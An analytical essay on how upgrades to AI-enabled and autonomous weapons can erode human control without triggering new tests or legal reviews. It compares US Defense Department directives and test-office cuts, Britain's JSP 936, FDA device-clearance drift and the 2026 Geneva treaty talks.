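The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". In the simplest case, it is the mode the weapon is in. Suppose the gun at the radio relay station has three modes. In manual mode, an operator aims and fires. In supervised mode, the gun fires by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. In automatic mode, it fires with nobody watching. A state transition matrix shows which states the gun can move between.

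| From | To manual | To supervised | To automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | – | Operator turns a key | Not possible |
| Supervised | Operator presses a button | – | Commander enters a code |
| Automatic | Operator presses a button | Not possible | – |

Now suppose that engineers plan four upgrades.

The first update adds a state, "networked", in which the gun fires at targets chosen by software at a distant headquarters. DOT&E can order tests of the new state. The matrix also grows from six possible transitions between states to 12, because the gun now has four states instead of three.

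The second lets the gun switch from manual to automatic if the operator's data link fails. This adds a new transition between existing states, and no person decides when it happens. DOT&E could reasonably order a new test of the whole gun.

The third update makes the gun switch from supervised to automatic mode when the link fails, as well as when a commander enters the code. The gun could already make this transition, so a matrix that records only whether each transition is possible stays the same. A matrix that also records the cause of each transition, as the table does, shows the change. The directive does not specify which kind testers should use.

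The fourth update cuts the time an operator has to press "stop" from ten seconds to five. It adds no new states or paths to the gun. Testers could treat the supervised state as "revised" and test it again, but they could also decide that nothing relevant has changed.

A programme can define its states more finely. If the gun's state includes its mode, whether the link is working, and which of two identification settings is on, the gun has 12 states and 132 possible transitions. Testers would notice more changes this way but would also have much more to test, so a programme short of time has a reason to define only a few states.

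The loss of the F/A-18 to a Patriot missile in 2003 shows why the definition matters. The batteries were in automatic mode with their launchers on standby. Firing mode and launcher status together make four states, and readying a launcher moved a battery from a state in which it could not fire to one in which the computer fired without human approval. Someone who considered only the firing mode would have missed the danger, because the mode stayed the same, but a matrix of all four states would have shown it. No upgrade had prompted anyone to draw up a matrix or run a test, because commanders had improvised the standby procedure during the war.

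### Safe behaviour and the operator's role

The retesting rules are mostly about whether the weapon behaves safely, and especially about preventing unintended engagements, which the directive defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. An upgrade can leave every safety feature intact and still give the operator less control. The gun's stop button works as well after the fourth upgrade as before, so it would pass a test even if few operators can decide to press it within five seconds.

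The directive does not list a smaller role for the operator as a reason in itself to run an operational test after an upgrade. Such a test, with a real crew, could reveal that five seconds is too short. The directive does cover operators elsewhere, such as in its rules on training.

### Software that is never finished

The software acquisition pathway is a set of buying rules for programmes that release software in frequent, usable versions. Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* dates the interim policy to January 2020 and the full instruction to that October. A programme on this pathway must have working software ready for use within a year of first committing money, and deliver new capability at least once a year after that. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to make the pathway its preferred route for software, including software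 in weapons.

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September 2026, repeats that preference and goes further. It covers nearly all of the department's software, including software embedded in equipment. Teams are to treat software as "never done" and release it frequently to learn what users need, as in Boehm's spiral but with much shorter cycles. They are to treat testing as one of several "continuous activities, not final gates", and leaders are to delegate decisions to the lowest practical level.

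Under this instruction, operational testers still have to evaluate software in realistic mission conditions. They are also supposed to plan tests early, watch the development, and accept automated test results and data from actual use if these are realistic enough. The department has a practical reason for wanting this. The operational test of Patriot's Build 7 lasted about eight months, and if releases had been monthly, the software would have been eight versions further on by the end.

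More of these releases will contain code written by AI, which the department calls a "force multiplier" for speed and quality. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. Programmes must also record the models and significant datasets they used. For software that itself uses AI, they must set performance benchmarks, check them before deployment and keep monitoring them afterwards. These safeguards are useful, and monitoring might reveal a slow decline that no single test would catch. But programmes might not classify a change in how a screen ranks targets as safety-critical, even though it can affect whom an operator attacks.

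The pressure to move quickly is greatest for counter-drone weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, describes a memorandum of 28 September 2026 that tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk and is meant to cut the time for approving tested systems to run on military networks from months to days or weeks. According to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), the memorandum also lets officials grant interim approvals if tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable, and a requester who gets no decision within 30 days notifies Hegseth's office. The memorandum generally gives lawyers ten days for a legal review once they have the necessary information.

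The memorandum also bars the services from reviewing a weapon's safety twice if its configuration and intended use are the same, except where a material change has created a new risk. This makes sense for two bases with identical guns, but it is less clear how the rule applies to software updates. New software changes the configuration, which suggests a new review is needed, but reviewers might skip an update that seems immaterial. Often, someone would have to test an update to know whether it had created a new risk. The task force that coordinates counter-drone defences will at least keep technical data and hazard assessments in one place, so reviewers could compare a new version with much older ones if they chose to.

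### A smaller test office

On 27 May 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, cut to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) also ended the office's contractor support, though the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days. Hegseth wrote that the office had redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

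Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) cites figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, showing that the office previously had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. A breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) starts from a lower total, 89, so it probably leaves out some posts. It also shows that the office had recovered some posts by January 2026.

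| Civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The oversight list also shrank from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because the department had cancelled or merged some of them. Even so, the number of programmes per civilian post in the office rose from two or three to almost six, then fell to about four after the partial recovery. These ratios understate the loss because they leave out the contractors.

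The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or kinds of warfare they knew little about. They also lost access to contractor-managed test data for about two months. Breaking Defense reported that electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise. That gap matters for autonomy because jamming is a common reason for a weapon to lose its link and enter a different operating state.

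Many newer programmes are not on the list. The "middle tier" is an acquisition route for prototypes and equipment that the services want to field quickly. As of February 2026, DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, according to GAO figures quoted in the lawmakers' letter. Staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. The directive's testing rules apply to middle-tier programmes too, but without DOT&E oversight, the service that wants the weapon mostly decides how thoroughly to follow them.

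GAO has shown that DOT&E has less capacity, but not that worse weapons have reached troops as a result. It finished its audit about a year after the cuts, which is early to look for such an effect, and much of its evidence comes from DOT&E employees. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that former defence officials thought the cuts could speed up fielding but reduce independent oversight.

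It has also become harder for outsiders to judge whether testing keeps up. DOT&E's unclassified annual reports, which describe how major weapons performed in testing, had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026, according to the Office of Senator Warren. Congress had asked DOT&E to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation affected testing, but it had not done so by May, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The public therefore has little recent evidence on how upgraded or AI-enabled weapons perform with real crews.

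Testers already have guidance. In early 2025, a few months before the cuts, the department published guidebooks on developmental testing of frequently updated software and of AI-enabled systems. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for improving test policies, including earlier involvement of testers, more iterative testing and continuing input from users. The department fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The lawmakers wrote in August 2026 that the department had not yet acted on any of the recommendations.

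### Are small releases easier to test?

Critics of the cuts do not necessarily oppose speed, as GAO's recommendations show. There is a good case that frequent small releases are safer than rare large ones. If a programme releases 60 changes together once a year and a test fails, engineers have 60 changes to investigate. With monthly releases, they start with five. If a fault appears just after a release, they can also repair it within a month instead of waiting most of a year.

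In 2003, Patriot crews were still working with known classification errors, an example of the harm that slow repair can do. The 2023 directive reflects this concern. Before a weapon that needs senior review is fielded, testers must show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Engineers can also reuse automated tests and add to them over time. After the loss of the Tornado, for instance, they could have added its flight path and its failure to answer IFF queries to a library of simulated cases, and tested every later version of the software against that library. A computer can run thousands of such cases overnight, far more than any crew could run in a field test. Delay is dangerous too, since a base waiting for approval of a better counter-drone weapon has to manage with the old one.

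These advantages apply mainly to the software. Simulation alone cannot show how well people catch the software's mistakes, because that requires testing people. Suppose operators catch 60 per cent of a targeting aid's errors in January but only a third in December, after 11 more monthly releases. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this drop, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, testers would need to plant about 50 errors in a simulator for each of the two versions. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong and each recommendation takes a minute to check, the test would take about 17 hours of crew time per version, which a large programme could easily provide.

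Smaller drops are much harder to detect. If the share of errors that operators catch falls from 60 to 50 per cent between two releases, testers need about 390 planted errors per version, or 130 hours, to detect it. A programme that briefly tests each release against the one before could miss several such drops in a row. Comparing December's version with the previous January's would take far less crew time and be more likely to reveal the loss. Testers would also need crews who had used the software for months, because people come to rely on a system gradually.

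## What rules would catch cumulative change?

A rule would catch cumulative change if it made reviewers compare each version of a weapon with a much earlier one, or judge the whole weapon against a fixed limit. Britain already has some rules of this kind for military AI, and researchers have proposed more. If reviewers compare a weapon with the wrong earlier version, even a rule with a sensible threshold may never trigger a review.

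### Counting from the right version

Suppose an army must review a weapon when two or more functions in its engagement sequence have become automatic. Operators of the first version do everything by hand. Five upgrades then automate detection, tracking, identification, selection and firing, one at a time.

| Function the upgrade automates | Added since the previous version | Added since the last reviewed version | Added since the first version |
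|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tracking | 1 | 2, review | 2, review |
| Identification | 1 | 1 | 3, review |
| Selection | 1 | 2, review | 4, review |
| Firing | 1 | 1 | 5, review |

An army that measures change from the previous version never reviews the weapon, even though the weapon ends up doing everything except assessing the result. If the army measures from the first version, the second upgrade triggers a review, and so does every later upgrade, including one that only fixes a screen. The army therefore has a good reason to measure change from the last version it reviewed.

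If each review resets the baseline, the army reviews the second and fourth upgrades. But the fifth, which lets the weapon fire by itself, adds only one function to the version last reviewed, so the army doesn't review it. If a configuration control board's routine approval also resets the baseline, the baseline is always the previous version and the army never holds a review.

One remedy is for the army to count changes from the last reviewed version when deciding whether a review is due, and for the reviewers to then compare the weapon with the first version. At the fourth upgrade, they would consider four automated functions instead of two. Automatic firing should also trigger a review, whatever the count. The US directive has a similar trigger, but with wide exemptions.

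Counts of functions are easy to manipulate. A programme that treats detection and tracking as one function delays its first review from the second upgrade to the third. A count would also miss a cut in the operator's time from 30 seconds to 10, so the rule would need limits in seconds as well.

### Britain's life-cycle rules

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, sets duties for the whole life of an AI system. It covers software that recognises objects in surveillance data or suggests courses of action, so it would apply to a British system like Maven. It includes both compulsory and recommended steps, and those in the table are compulsory.

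| Event | What staff must do |
|---|---|
| A project begins, or a material change alters its risks | Assess the ethical risks |
| People start to use the system in a new context | Re-examine how people control it and who is accountable |
| Developers update or retrain the AI | Test its existing behaviour as well as the new behaviour |
| A year passes | Each major branch of the ministry gives a senior official a statement of assurance, backed by evidence |
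| The system behaves outside acceptable limits | Take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it |

The rule on new contexts covers changes that involve no engineering. If Britain moved an AI-guided gun from the desert to a hill above a village, staff would have to re-examine the operator's control even if the software stayed the same. Programme staff could weaken this rule by describing the original context broadly, for example as "defence of bases and their surroundings".

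Staff must also analyse how people and AI divide the work in every mode and at every level of autonomy. If a programme kept this analysis with each version of a weapon, reviewers could compare the first with the latest and see which checks had disappeared. This would add little work, since the analysis is already required, but JSP 936 does not expressly require the comparison. The record would also need to include how much time the operator has and how many weapons they oversee, which an entry such as "operator approves target" leaves out.

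The rules are weakest for the weapons with the longest upgrade histories. New projects must comply from the start, but for older AI the ministry only recommends compliance as far as possible, and staff may tailor the requirements if they assess and manage the extra risk.

Another weakness is that how senior a system's approver must be depends on the system's "residual risk", meaning the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. The operator's check is one of these safeguards. A programme that assumes operators will catch most errors can get a lower risk rating and a more junior approver, even though operators may catch fewer errors as they come to trust the software.

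Staff may also argue that a new AI system is acceptable because it is no riskier than whatever it replaces. Suppose their tests cannot detect a difference of less than two percentage points. Five successive replacements, each 1.5 points worse than the last, could then raise an error rate from 5 to 12.5 per cent without failing a test. Comparing the last system with the first would easily reveal the change.

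Britain is still putting JSP 936 into practice. The ministry describes it as in many ways an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a report by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow that identifies eight areas of difficulty, including managing evidence and the interaction between people and AI. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* adds that contracts do not yet contain concrete terms for the duty to keep monitoring AI. The ministry may therefore have to monitor a model without a clear right to the supplier's data.

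The United States has a similar problem. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examines the software acquisition pathway and concludes that controls for AI often exist in principle but are missing from programmes' day-to-day guidance. It considers a separate AI branch of the pathway, which would help only if programmes could not avoid it by labelling their products ordinary software.

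### Fixed baselines, expiry dates and continuous review

CSIS recommends that the British ministry test AI models before buying them and use the results as a baseline. If a model in service drifted too far from its baseline, it would be evaluated again. Contracts would list the events that require a decision about retraining, such as incident reports from operators, and name the person who decides. The ministry would have to pay for monitoring throughout the system's life, and CSIS wants it to protect that money from the start.

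This would detect a decline in the model, but not necessarily in the operator, who might stop checking a model that remained accurate. Testers would also need a working copy of the old version for a full comparison. CSIS wants a neutral third party to hold copies of models and training data in case a supplier fails or refuses access. The same archive could preserve the versions that officials approved.

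Dutch legal reviewers can already set an expiry date on a weapon's approval, which would require a new review even if nobody had noticed a change. Britain's yearly statements are a weaker version of this, because each covers a whole branch of the ministry and no weapon automatically loses its approval. NSPM-11's annual review covers only the US directive. Expiry dates would create a lot of work. An army with 120 weapons and three-year approvals would have to complete 40 reviews a year, and reviewers would find nothing new in many of them. Officials might also renew approvals as a formality, since it is harder to withdraw a weapon that troops rely on than to refuse a new one.

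Buchan rejects the lifelong legal review that Australia's guide and Damian Copeland favour, and puts more of the burden on engineers. If they cannot show that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure, reviewers may have to restrict it to defensive uses or stable surroundings, or require direct human control whenever it is in use. These limits would contain the effects of later learning without requiring a lawyer to examine every change. But they would give up much of the advantage of learning software, and a military could interpret "defensive" very broadly.

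Continuous legal review would probably consist of automated tests, with a lawyer called in when a result crossed a limit. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) says that American and British rules do not specify how their principles apply to weapons that adapt, and argues that any standard of human control needs rigorous behavioural tests. Whoever set the limits for the automated tests would largely decide how much a weapon could change before anyone reviewed it.

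### How similarity drifts in medical devices

American medical device regulators have long dealt with products that change in small steps. Under the 510(k) process, a manufacturer can sell a new device if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as its predicate. The new device can later serve as the predicate for another. The tenth device in such a chain may have little in common with the first, even if each one closely resembles its predicate.

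After the FDA clears a medical device, the manufacturer initially decides whether a change needs a new application. According to the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), a new application is needed if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in intended use. For smaller changes, the manufacturer must keep records and show them to an FDA investigator on request. The Pentagon does not have to show its records on exempt weapons to an outside investigator.

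There is good evidence that devices can drift from their origins even when each is judged similar to an earlier one. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* traced the predicates (the earlier devices used for comparison) of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021, and found that more than a third originated from devices without AI. The FDA permits this if the intended use is the same and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness, according to draft guidance reproduced by Innolitics. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain of predicates. As a hypothetical example, software that measures an organ might become the precedent for software that looks for tumours in it.

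It is less clear that the drift has harmed patients. The same study found only a few recalls that might have affected the AI components. RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals, reported that manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 AI devices cleared up to August 2024, or 4.8 per cent, after an average of 1.2 years. To link recalls to drift, someone would have to compare devices that had moved far from their predicates in function with devices that had not.

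The FDA also lets manufacturers get some AI changes approved in advance. A "predetermined change control plan" should list the intended changes, describe how the manufacturer will make and test them, assess their effects and explain how users will be told. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan, and that 72 per cent of the plans included all four elements. The researchers could not tell why so few manufacturers used the plans.

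A similar plan for a counter-drone gun might let engineers retrain its software on new types of drone, as long as the software mistook aircraft for drones no more often than the approved version did and operators still had 30 seconds to decide. Any other change would need a review. Such a plan suits predictable updates better than spiral development, which can add functions that nobody planned at the start. A programme could try to cover those functions with a vague entry such as "improved target recognition", and reviewers would have to refuse it.

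Outsiders could study the drift in medical devices because FDA databases are public. Weapons reviews are usually secret, so nobody outside government can trace a missile's approvals this way. The US Congress receives a yearly report on autonomous weapons until 2029, and JSP 936 says its evidence should reassure ministers and, through them, Parliament. According to Buchan, France has suggested that states exchange information about their review procedures. These measures take little effort, but a government can describe its procedures or list its approvals without revealing how much any weapon has changed. Giving a legislative committee the first and latest records of the operator's tasks would be more useful. This may need to be done in secret, since an enemy could exploit details such as decision times.

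### The cost of delay

Slow reviews can also lead to deaths, as in the Lieber Institute's scenario of tanks disguised with tyres. CSIS cites a 2025 European Defence Agency finding that military AI needs updates too often for each one to go through the full qualification process.

Suppose an air defence battery makes two mistaken engagements a month, and a software fix would reduce this to one. A six-month review before installation would then allow six avoidable mistakes. If one such fix in ten contains a hidden fault that causes ten mistakes before anyone notices, skipping the review would cause one mistake on average. The army should therefore install the fix and review it afterwards. Reviewing first may be better for an upgrade that extends automatic fire to a new class of target, because a fault could do far more harm. But a base under attack from a new kind of drone may need that upgrade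 just as urgently.

The FDA is likely to require a new application even when a change to a device is meant to significantly reduce a known risk. But according to RAPS, the FDA said in its 2016 draft guidance that two kinds of software change usually would not need one: updates that only strengthen cybersecurity, and changes that only return a device to its last cleared specification. An army could adopt the second exception for weapons, so that a fix restoring the approved behaviour could be installed immediately.

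CSIS proposes a fast route for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data for the same conditions. Material changes, such as a new architecture, new operating conditions or a different level of risk, would still need full review. As the tanks and tractors example showed, someone would have to test an update before classing it as routine, though an automated test on recorded images might take only a night.

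Clear rules may save time. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which proposes an assurance plan covering a system's whole life, argues that uncertainty about testing and acquisition has slowed the Pentagon's adoption of AI, and that clear, consistent requirements would speed it up. This is plausible for a programme office that now has to guess what reviewers want.

Some of the most useful checks need not delay an update. Officials could file a new record of the operator's tasks with each release and compare the weapon with its first version every two years while troops continued to use it. But some losses of control would affect crews for months before officials discovered them.

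### What the Geneva talks could add

An international agreement could set a common minimum, since national rules bind only the country that adopts them. Earlier texts from the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons suggest two ways of dealing with upgrades. The guiding principles that governments endorsed in 2019 allow for human involvement at various stages of a weapon's life cycle. They also repeat the duty to review "new" weapons, again without defining the word.

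The other way is to ban autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human control, as the November 2024 draft would have done. A state would then have to judge a weapon in its present form and could not excuse the latest upgrade as minor. But governments would still have to agree on how much control is appropriate.

In November 2026 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decided to begin drafting rules, though many had wanted more. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a Peruvian ambassador's proposal for 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries had asked for 25 days and a draft in 2027. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

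The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, however, and *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that they could not agree to negotiate a binding ban. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. The talks ended on 21 November, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The parties settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding.

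Experts have two years to draw up the text, and a weapon with monthly software releases would go through 24 versions in that time. A voluntary text, unlike a binding rule, would not oblige states to check their existing weapons against it. It could still recommend that states review modified weapons and record what operators do, but any one of the 128 parties could block even these recommendations.
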